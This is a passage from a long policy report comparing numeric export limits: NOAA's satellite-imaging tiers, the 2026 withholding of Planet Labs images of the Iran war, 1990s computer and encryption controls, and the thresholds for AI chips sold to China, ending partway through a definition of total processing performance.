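The average time to issue a licence fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023. These figures somewhat understate the wait, because NOAA starts counting only when it accepts an application as complete. At a listening session in 2024, participants complained that the discussions before that point were opaque and unpredictable in length.

The rule's effect on the size of the industry is harder to judge. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of companies with licences rose from 42 to 54, while the number of academic licensees fell from 26 to 21. Lighter rules did not produce a growing number of applicants, since NOAA was issuing fewer new licences, only 11 in 2024 up to early October. This need not mean fewer satellites, because one licence can cover a whole constellation.

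As of August 2026, NOAA's 2020 rule was unchanged. A March 2026 proposal for authorising new kinds of space activity would leave NOAA's legal duties in place, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Releases Updated Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026). Congress has shown more interest in how NOAA explains its decisions than in changing the tiers. On 24 March 2025 the House of Representatives passed the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1325* (2025), which would require a yearly list of all applications and licences by tier, with the reason for each classification. The Senate received it the next day. The bill is meant to let Congress monitor how the rules affect the industry's growth, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 1325, the Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025*.

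### Is "substantially the same" too vague?

A company could easily tell whether a satellite fell above or below the draft's 15 m limit. The "substantially the same" test doesn't offer that certainty, because its list of factors is open-ended, NOAA weighs them "holistically", and NOAA calls its published tables only a starting point. NOAA has published a 25% margin for radar but none for photographs. An American satellite at 0.25 m produces 1.44 times as many pixels over the same area as the French one at 0.30 m, and a company can't tell from the rule or the tables whether a customer would accept one in place of the other.

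The tables have also become less informative. In mid-2023 NOAA removed the best American figures, which had helped applicants tell Tier 2 from Tier 3, and the column showing how often each satellite returns to the same place. NOAA bases the entries on public sources such as advertisements. In late 2022 it declined to count 0.30 m images from China's Jilin-1 satellites, because the data was not yet on sale and China restricted sales of anything finer than 0.5 m. Half a year later it listed Jilin-1 at 0.30 m, citing a distributor's latest advertising.

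In the rule's defence, applicants can submit their own evidence of what is on sale and appeal against their tier. They also risk less than they did under the old system, in which officials could attach unpublished conditions to any licence and add more later. A company that misjudges its tier now faces shutter control or a temporary limit rather than an indefinite one. A precise limit would have helped companies little if it had been set at 15 m. Vagueness is more of a problem for outsiders, who can't check whether NOAA treats similar satellites alike, though the list in H.R. 1325 would help with that.

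The test also measures the wrong kind of similarity for security purposes. NOAA states that it looks for market substitutes and does not consider whether two products pose the same risks. Getting images a few hours sooner might matter to an army but not to a mapping company. The Defense and State departments can raise such concerns when they contest a tier, so a judgement about risk can still affect the outcome.

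### Limits that only loosen

NOAA acknowledges that a satellite can move to a less restricted tier but not back. If a single foreign competitor puts an American satellite in Tier 1 and then goes out of business, the American satellite stays there, and the government can no longer restrict its images even though only American companies sell images like them.

The problem would extend to later satellites. If a company applied to license an identical American satellite after the foreign company had closed, the new satellite would belong in Tier 2, because only an American licensee would still be selling the data. The government could order the newer satellite's operator to stop taking pictures, but the order would achieve little because the older satellite could keep taking them.

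One reason to accept this is that investors need to know what a satellite's operator will be allowed to sell before they fund the satellite. Commenters told NOAA that conditions imposed after a licence was issued were very harmful to individual companies and to investment. Another reason is that a capability one foreign company has sold is likely to become available elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for photographs, which several countries sell at similar resolutions. It is weaker for products with only one foreign supplier, and ICEYE may have been the only foreign supplier of the sharpest radar images in 2023.

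Companies, by contrast, complain that limits loosen too slowly. In *Remote Sensing*, the Satellite Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, welcomes the tiers but asks for regular reviews so that outdated conditions do not hold its members back. The rule sets deadlines for reviewing temporary conditions but none for moving a satellite from Tier 2 to Tier 1. That move depends on NOAA noticing a foreign rival or on someone sending in evidence. NOAA's long neglect of the Israel limit shows why companies might want a firmer commitment.

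### Who bears the risk?

Under the old rules, companies bore most of the cost of protecting military secrets, in lost sales. By design, the 2020 rule moved much of that burden to the government, which has to learn to operate under sharper cameras and radars. NOAA argued that the government must do this anyway, since it cannot control foreign satellites.

The argument is strong for Tier 1, because foreign companies already sell the images, but less convincing for Tier 3, where by definition nobody does. When a temporary Tier 3 condition expires, the United States may be the first to put a new kind of image on the world market, and its armed forces face a risk that they could have postponed. NOAA answered that foreign equivalents would probably be under development within three years, and that a longer restriction would only encourage them. Radar partly supports this view. ICEYE's rating rose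 fivefold in about half a year, but it remained far below what American licences allowed.

The Secretary of Defense's power to keep a condition beyond three years is the main protection against a serious mistake, and it has been used to retain some conditions. There is no public information on whether the rest of the arrangement has harmed the armed forces. In its 2024 briefing, the Office of Space Commerce said it had yet to assess the rule's effect on national security.

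## Can one government still keep satellite images off the market?

The 2020 rule rests on the view that restricting American images achieves little once foreign companies sell similar ones. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested that view. Planet Labs, an American company, withheld nearly all its new images of the region at the US government's request. The public lost access to those images for months, but journalists bought others from Europe and Asia, and Iran had images of its own.

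### Planet's three steps

Planet operates more than 200 satellites and is the only commercial operator that photographs most of the world's land once a day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). In the first days of the Iran war, news organisations relied on commercial images, many of them Planet's. Before the Pentagon had given details, the images showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. They also showed that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where about 175 people died. President Trump denied American involvement. News organisations have since reported that a US military investigation found the United States responsible, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War*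 (2026).

Planet restricted its images in three steps and then reopened its archive.

| Date | What Planet did | Length of the hold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Held new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | 4 days |
| 9 March | Added Iran and nearby allied bases | 14 days |
| 4 April | Withheld images of the whole conflict region taken since 9 March | Indefinite |
| By 5 July | Restored access to images taken since 9 March | |

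AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) describes the first step. Planet notified customers of the second on 9 March, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), though CJR dates it to 11 March. In April Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the region. Planet expected to withhold them until the conflict ended, as Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, but would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

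A shaky ceasefire began on 8 April, but Planet kept the hold for almost three more months. The archive it then reopened contained about 250,000 high-resolution images and showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). Because of the indefinite hold, a picture taken on 9 March came out about 17 weeks later, rather than on 23 March as it would have under the two-week delay.

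American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July. It is unclear whether Planet tightened its rules again then, but restrictions were in force in the autumn. On 6 October the American image dealer Apollo Mapping told its clients that the "no-go security zones" had shrunk significantly in recent weeks (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). In November Abdel-Ghani, summarising a New York Times video, described limits that covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), published on 30 November, also lists Gaza and southern Lebanon among the areas affected by Planet's limits. The zones had probably shrunk since the spring but not disappeared, though none of these accounts gives exact boundaries.

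### A request instead of an order

Vantor, the successor to DigitalGlobe, said by contrast that it "independently determines" its restrictions and that no government had mandated them, according to AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). In April it told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it. It also told Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that its controls were not a response to a specific government request. The controls limit who can order new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating, or which adversaries are targeting. Vantor had withheld pictures of American and allied bases for years.

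This seems to conflict with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Officials may have seen no need to approach a company that already withheld the images that worried them most. For customers, the difference was small. Vantor gave the press some pictures of the region early in the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but it soon stopped its occasional releases of Gulf images.

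Ollie Ballinger, who monitors wars by satellite, says companies complied without an order "because the American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*). Defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and had expanded by more than 50% in the previous year. At the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon had to buy exclusive rights to keep pictures off the market, but by 2026 a request was enough to make Planet withhold them.

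The companies may also have agreed with the aim. Planet had earlier imposed a 30-day delay on images of Gaza, and it said in March that it had consulted experts inside and outside government about the risk to allied troops and civilians. Both firms said then that no government had ordered the limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. The government's power over licences, an important source of American influence according to The National (2026), gave them another reason to cooperate. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

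According to CJR, the government has never formally invoked shutter control, and the agencies CJR approached about the 2026 restrictions declined to comment or did not reply. The rules suggest several reasons for preferring a request:

- Shutter control no longer applies to satellites in Tier 1, the class that holds most American licences. An order might have missed some of the satellites that officials cared about.
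- An order must cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. An indefinite hold on images of a whole region would be difficult to defend under that test.
- An order could end up in court. CJR thinks the government would be fairly safe there, because the order would go to a satellite company and not to a publisher, but the government has never issued one for a court to rule on.

A voluntary request avoids all three problems. The government doesn't have to publish its reasons or set an end date, and news organisations have no formal decision to challenge. A company can refuse, but that risk is small when the government is its main customer.

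Congress may want firmer restrictions. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the commercial imaging industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Restrictions written into purchasing contracts could apply even to a contractor whose satellites are exempt from shutter control.

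### What journalists found elsewhere

Journalists who needed sharp pictures could buy them from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Others bought from dealers in Australia, South Korea and Germany that resell images from European, South American and Asian satellites. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reports growing interest in monitoring the war after the American supply stopped.

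Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, gives its images away. Its Sentinel-2 camera satellites have a resolution of 10 m, which is enough to show large objects. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg found tankers that were probably loading oil off Iran's Kharg Island, and Reuters identified a suspected oil spill nearby covering dozens of square kilometres. The investigative group Bellingcat mapped damage across Iran and the Gulf with radar data from Sentinel-1.

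The Washington Post's count of damage to American bases shows how much reporters could learn by combining sources. Iran had published satellite pictures of its strikes, which might have been faked. According to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, the Post located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. At Sentinel-2's resolution of 10 m, a building 40 m long and 20 m wide covers only 8 pixels, compared with 3,200 at half a metre, so the images could confirm that a building had changed but show little of how. The reporters also laid the Iranian pictures over the last sharp Planet images, and they found ten damaged structures in Planet's older archive that Iran had not shown. In May they reported damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had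 acknowledged.

The hold did not keep the damage secret, but it made the count slower and less precise. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have allowed a more exact analysis and removed any doubt about the pictures' authenticity.

Planet's daily coverage was harder to replace than its resolution. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said researchers' main problem was now "cadence and revisit rate rather than quality", according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*. Anyone ordering a single picture from Airbus has to know where to look. Planet's daily pictures of almost everywhere let Bellingcat find events nobody had reported, or follow ships that were hiding their position.

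Even the European supply was not fully independent of the United States. On 26 May, US officials asked the EU to delay releasing Copernicus images, and the EU Council agreed on 13 July. The Council wanted to prevent any state or group from using the images to threaten the interests of the EU, its members or their allies in the region, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* (2026). Airbus declined to explain its policy on images of the region. Apollo Mapping, which sells both Airbus and Vantor images, did not say which company's images it had been unable to deliver.

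The EU's restriction was much milder than Planet's. It delays Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. A day's delay can conceal a ship's current position, but a destroyed building will still be visible when the images are released.

### What Iran could see

Officials worried that Iran would use commercial images to target American forces. CJR reports no evidence that Iran used images from any American company. Some specialists told Bryan-Low and Roulette (2026, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*) that Iran could be getting commercial images, including through other adversaries of the United States. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* says Iran used commercial images, along with others that China and Russia probably provided, to target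 American facilities in the Gulf.

Iran has only one high-resolution imaging satellite of its own, Khayyam, but Iran published pictures documenting more than a hundred strikes on sites that the United States and its partners controlled. Hill concluded that the Iranians had "actually quite good targeting of their own".

On 8 May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies, alleging that they had provided satellite imagery to Iran. One had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024, according to the Financial Times, as cited by CJR. Another, MizarVision of Hangzhou, published images and analysis of American force movements during the war, according to Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026). The two cases call for different responses, because a government might discourage a company from selling images or satellites to Iran, but anybody can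 copy a picture once MizarVision has posted it online.

The United States can use sanctions to pressure companies that need no American licence, but there is little public evidence of how the sanctioned firms responded. In December, NEWSru.co.il quoted Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, as saying that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same areas and so get round the American restrictions.

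Withholding Planet's images may still have had some effect. A single satellite cannot photograph every base every day, whereas Planet's fleet comes close. The American hold may have left Iran with older information if Chinese suppliers were slow or selective, but it made almost no difference if they provided fresh pictures whenever Iran asked. The public evidence does not show which happened.

### Two weeks or indefinitely

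An old picture is of little use for attacking something that moves. An air-defence battery may have left long before a two-week delay ends, and a ship certainly will have. New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026) argues that the time between taking and releasing a picture matters as much as its resolution. The two-week delay also let the public eventually see what had happened. While it was in force, Planet's images showed ships on fire in an Iranian port and wrecked buildings at an American base, according to The Pioneer's *Satellite images reveal Iran war damage*.

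The case for delaying satellite images longer than the usual 24 or 48 hours rests on the length of the war. "I don't think anyone was prepared for a protracted war," an analyst named Lewis said in Hvylya's report. Those shorter delays suited brief exchanges of fire, but Iran was now launching missiles in waves over several weeks, and it would want to know what each wave had hit before launching the next. A damaged radar may take months to repair, so even a two-week-old image could help Iran decide whether to strike it again.

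That argument might justify holding images of American bases for more than two weeks, though Iran had its own pictures of many of the bases. It is weaker for pictures of southern Lebanon or of damage inside Iran, which Iran could inspect from the ground. Lair agreed that commercial images should be kept from people choosing targets but told CJR, "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem." Lair doubted that the indefinite hold helped further and guessed that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

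Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, was also suspicious. She thought the hold affected Americans' understanding of the war more than it affected the battlefield. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar (now Vantor), doubted that protecting troops was the whole explanation. The restrictions spread to places without an official American military presence, which supports their doubts. But the ceasefire was fragile, and American attacks resumed within days of the archive's return, so officials had some reason to be cautious after April. We can only infer their motives, but the evidence supports a delay much better than an indefinite hold.

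Withholding the images clearly hindered investigators. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that even a two-week delay made the group less certain about events while they were still unfolding. Benjamin Strick, another investigator, considers the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike the most important, because governments are still arguing over what happened. A delay long enough to protect troops will therefore often cover the period when independent checking matters most.

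### Why national limits never became a common one

Other governments also restrict satellite images, but in different ways. Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 requires sellers of high-grade data to check each order for sensitivity, based on the customer, the area shown and the speed of delivery. Sensitive orders need a government permit. Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act of 2005 relies on operating licences, as American law does, and lets ministers interrupt a satellite's service. China reportedly limits sales to images no finer than 0.5 m, though in late 2022 NOAA did not know whether this applied to foreign customers.

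These rules would be difficult to combine into a single resolution limit. A Chinese company could respect a half-metre limit and still sell Iran useful pictures of an airbase. A German company could sell a much sharper image to a mapping agency and refuse the same image to an unknown buyer. Governments also apply many of these rules case by case and in private, so one country cannot easily check whether another is complying with an agreement.

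A larger obstacle is that governments want to hide different places. In 2000 Canada and the United States agreed to control commercial satellites in ways that protected their shared security interests, which was easier for two close allies than it would be for rivals. The EU accepted a short delay in 2026 because its members judged that their own interests were at risk. China had no comparable reason to hide American bases. Sometimes the country being photographed negotiates with the sellers instead. In May 2024 Ukraine announced a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory.

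A seller outside such an agreement also gains customers whenever the others hold back images. The 2026 restrictions may have increased the number of sellers. Vantor's chief executive, Dan Smoot, told Payload's *The State of EO 2026* (2026) that the biggest change in the industry was countries' demand for their own imaging systems. The United Arab Emirates already has five radar satellites with 25 cm resolution, and the American government cannot switch them off. The last three entered full operation on 9 June 2026.

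Kelevitch thinks this independence is easy to exaggerate. The Emirates' satellites came from a partnership with Finland's ICEYE, so future ones depend partly on Finnish and EU export policy. Pakistan relies on Chinese rockets to launch its satellites. A supplier's government can therefore still influence who gets an imaging satellite, even when it has no say over the pictures the satellite takes.

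## What happened to earlier limits on computers and encryption?

The United States also set numeric limits on exports of fast computers and strong encryption. It raised the computer limit almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, and in 2000 it removed the limit on encryption key length for most buyers. Foreign suppliers did less to undermine the computer limit than the limit on satellite image resolution, because the computers that came to exceed it were mostly American.

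### From 195 to 190,000

In the early 1990s officials began to rate computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated the rating from a machine's hardware, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled, much as the current rules for AI chips do. They didn't have to test the machine on a real program, so the rating was simple to apply but only a rough guide to what the machine could do.

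The government wanted to keep fast computers out of foreign programmes for nuclear weapons, missiles, code-breaking and submarine detection. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the only other important maker, to control sales jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) says that computer controls were "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of hostile countries secretly acquiring and using Western supercomputers.

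The table shows how the limit rose. From 1996 on, the figures are for a group of about 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Machines the US and Japan defined as supercomputers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers |
| | 7,000 | Civilian buyers |
| By mid-2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
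| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |
| April 2006 | Replaced by a new measure | All buyers |

### A limit between two moving figures

Before the 1996 change, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued in a study for the Commerce and Defense departments that a limit makes sense only if it lies between two figures. The lower figure is the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get anyway, by building it or buying one that nobody can track. The upper figure is the least computing power needed for the next important military use. If the lower figure rises above the upper one, no useful limit exists.

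A computer is hard to control when it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through dealers. Manufacturers told Goodman and colleagues that they would lose track of a model once between 200 and several thousand were in use. The researchers assumed this happened about two years after a model went on sale, when second-hand machines began to circulate. The fastest uncontrollable machines in 1995 were servers from Silicon Graphics and Cray. A customer could buy a small Silicon Graphics machine for little more than $100,000 and later add processors without the company's help.

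To find the upper figure, the researchers asked engineers on military projects for the slowest computer that would still do their job. One group of uses, including sonar development and radar processing, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting and nuclear blast simulation, started at about 10,000.

| Year | Fastest uncontrollable machine | Next group of military uses | Room for a limit |
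|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 1997 (forecast) | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400 |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | Over 16,000 | Both groups overtaken | None below these groups |

A limit of 7,000 would therefore have worked in 1995 but not in 1997, when it would have covered machines that anyone could get. Raising it to 10,000 would have meant giving up control over the first group of uses. The upper figure also changes, because better software lets engineers do the same job with less computing power. But new uses appear at the top of the range, so the authors did not expect demanding applications to run out. For example, one planned type of towed sonar needed at least 120,000 MTOPS to process its signals. The authors recommended reviewing both figures at least once a year.

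Many other military uses were already beyond the reach of export controls. A large number of the roughly 600 research and testing projects in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and controls could not stop a country from designing its first nuclear weapon. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, that controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

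### How much did foreign makers matter?

The government's 1996 limit for civilian buyers, 7,000 MTOPS, was at the top of the range the study supported. Its limit for military buyers, 2,000, was less than half the speed of machines the study described as uncontrollable. Officials could not explain that figure to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticises the study for not estimating what it would cost to track computers and for examining only American military uses, not what China or Russia could do with faster machines. GAO found little foreign competition. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two reported no sales to the countries of concern, and Japan had its own export controls. China, India and Russia built their own computers, but these were few and of lower quality. In testimony that year,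 GAO concluded that foreign suppliers had not affected American companies' sales.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that what mattered was whether a buyer could get the machine from any source. The department had the better argument on this point, because a Chinese laboratory that bought a second-hand American server through a dealer did not need a Japanese supplier. But the department had little evidence of how often such purchases happened, and agencies could not show GAO a case in which a country of concern had upgraded an American machine past the limit.

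The looser rules allowed sensitive buyers to obtain computers. Companies now had to judge for themselves whether a customer was civilian or military, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. By then, Congress had required companies to give the government ten days' notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. It also required officials to check the machines after delivery, but these checks could establish only where a computer was, not what it was being used for.

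Controls also encouraged at least one foreign programme. India bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather service in 1986, under conditions that kept scientists outside the service from using it. Goodman and colleagues report that frustration with such conditions and the high price of foreign machines led Indian institutes to build their own. By the mid-1990s India had installed more than 30 of its Param computers at home and in countries including Germany and Russia. This is better evidence that a restriction created a competitor than anything in the satellite case, although the Param machines ran on Western processors.

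### How clusters got round the limit

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a job among them. The MTOPS limit applied to each machine as it was sold, so a buyer could import many computers below the limit, or buy them locally, and connect them without asking permission. In 1995 there was no approved way to calculate a cluster's rating.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated at 3,000 to 4,000. About 20 of these processors would have reached 70,000 if their ratings simply added up, though a real cluster loses some speed in communication between machines. The government had chosen 28,000 because it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available within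 months, and it had left clusters out of the calculation.

Clusters handled some jobs better than others. Analysing thousands of separate images divides easily because each machine can work alone. In a weather forecast, each patch of air affects its neighbours, so the machines must constantly exchange results. In 1995, the network they used for this was 10 to 100 times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing projects they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. Many of the others needed tightly connected processors, and military aircraft had no room or power for a rack of office machines.

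Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that clusters did not match single fast computers. The State Department argued a year later that clusters had made effective control impossible. Both departments were partly right, because the limit could still make some military work slower and less reliable but could no longer cap a country's computing power.

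### A wrong forecast and a new measure

In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration expected ten American and foreign companies to be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors within months. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of the ten, the American company Unisys, was making such a server by May, and some of the others had no plans to make one. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability.

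The commercial pressure was also weaker than it looked. In 2001 American companies applied for only 16 licences for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. The security stakes were higher, because computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

The United States raised its limit alone, before its partners did. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could sell faster machines without a licence than their Japanese or European rivals could. The group adopted the American figure in December 2002, and the United States updated its general control list to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

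By then few experts defended MTOPS. The formula gave credit for simple operations that cheap processors performed for video and sound, which could overstate their scientific usefulness by up to a factor of two. It also failed to separate mass-market machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once and suit many military calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure called weighted teraflops (WT). The new formula counts trillions of high-precision operations per second and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 WT, so a machine needed a licence above

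0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second with vector processors, or

0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion with ordinary ones.

The bureau said this level reflected the foreign computing capacity shown by Chinese clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers. Foreign supply had thus become part of the official reasoning, a decade after American mass production began to push the limit up. Agencies still had no record of why they had chosen 0.75 over other figures, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002 would no longer need one.

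### Forty bits

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. For a well-designed cipher, key length directly measures the eavesdropper's work, so it was more closely tied to what worried the government than pixel size or MTOPS was.

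The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted, and the FBI feared that criminals and terrorists would use encryption to make wiretaps useless. Neither agency needed to keep strong encryption from everyone, because most people use whatever comes with their software. Most of that software was American, so export limits could keep much foreign traffic readable even if determined users found stronger encryption.

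| Date | Longest key in exported mass-market software | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | One of two approved ciphers |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | A promise to develop "key recovery", which would give the authorities access to keys |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | Technical review, without the promise |
| January 2000 | Any length | One-time technical review |

Banks could get stronger encryption throughout, and sales to embargoed countries stayed illegal.

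### Why the limit on keys fell

A limit on key length was useful only if the NSA could break the permitted keys and nobody else could. As computers got cheaper, other people could break them too. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. A 56-bit key would have taken him about 26 years with the same machines, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Exported software that met the limit could no longer protect a customer from a criminal with that much money.

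Free software made the limit easy to avoid. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters published the source code of a later version as a book, took it to Europe and scanned it into a computer. Australian programmers wrote a free encryption library that anyone could build into other products, and another Australian program upgraded exported Netscape browsers to full-strength encryption.

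Foreign companies were selling strong encryption too. A survey by researchers at George Washington University and elsewhere counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The survey is firmer evidence of foreign availability than GAO found for computers, but it does not show how many people used the products. American companies still dominated browsers and office software.

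The courts pressured the government but did not settle the matter. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code was speech and that a licence requirement was censorship before publication. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, but withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case. Before the court could decide, the government changed the rules to let people publish source code online if they notified the government. This removed much of Bernstein's complaint.

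Industry pressure probably best explains the timing. Software companies said that foreign customers would not buy products known to be weak, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The White House announced its change of policy that September, before Congress could force one. Foreign products, free software and broken keys all strengthened the companies' case. If strong encryption had been unavailable elsewhere, the security agencies could have answered that security justified the lost sales.

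As with computers, the United States relaxed its controls further than an agreement among suppliers required. In December 1998, after American lobbying for tighter controls, the Wassenaar countries agreed on a 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption. Just over a year later, the United States let its companies export encryption with keys of any length. A common limit protects each government's companies from being undercut by the others, but it doesn't stop a government from deciding to allow more sales.

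### What the limit on keys achieved

The controls did give the agencies more time. Through most of the 1990s, the ordinary foreign user of an American browser had 40-bit encryption, and some companies also sold the weak version in the United States to avoid maintaining two. The NSA sometimes secured more than a limit on key length. In 1996 Lotus began exporting its Notes software with 64-bit keys, but the program sent 24 of those bits with each message in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

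How much intelligence this produced remains secret. In 1996, a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. The committee thought strong encryption also helped security by protecting American companies and networks from spies and thieves.

Some software also continued to support weak keys after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the short keys from 1990s export software.

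## How well have numeric limits on AI chips held?

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for fast AI chips sold to China. The rule's main speed threshold, 4,800, is still in force in December 2026, but the government now considers licences for chips more than three times that fast. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through smugglers and overseas data centres. Competition from Chinese chipmakers explains only part of this, because they still make fewer and slower chips than Nvidia, the American market leader.

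### The first rule and the chips made to fit it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the limit on the grounds that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. The bureau called the control "unilateral" and expected to refuse most license applications. The control also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which mattered because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips.

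A chip needed a licence only if it met two tests:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out.

The second test targeted large clusters. Developers train a big model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the chips idle.

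Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the first limit, and the chip's links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia cut the links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same to the faster H100, whose links ran at 900 GB/s, and called that version the H800. The A800 and H800 could still do arithmetic as fast as the original chips.

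The slower links were inconvenient, but good engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the bureau dropped the link test. One of its replies to commenters in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that it kept the test, but the new limits contain none, and the law firm Baker McKenzie confirms the removal. The bureau also gave the speed measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a clearer definition:

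TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

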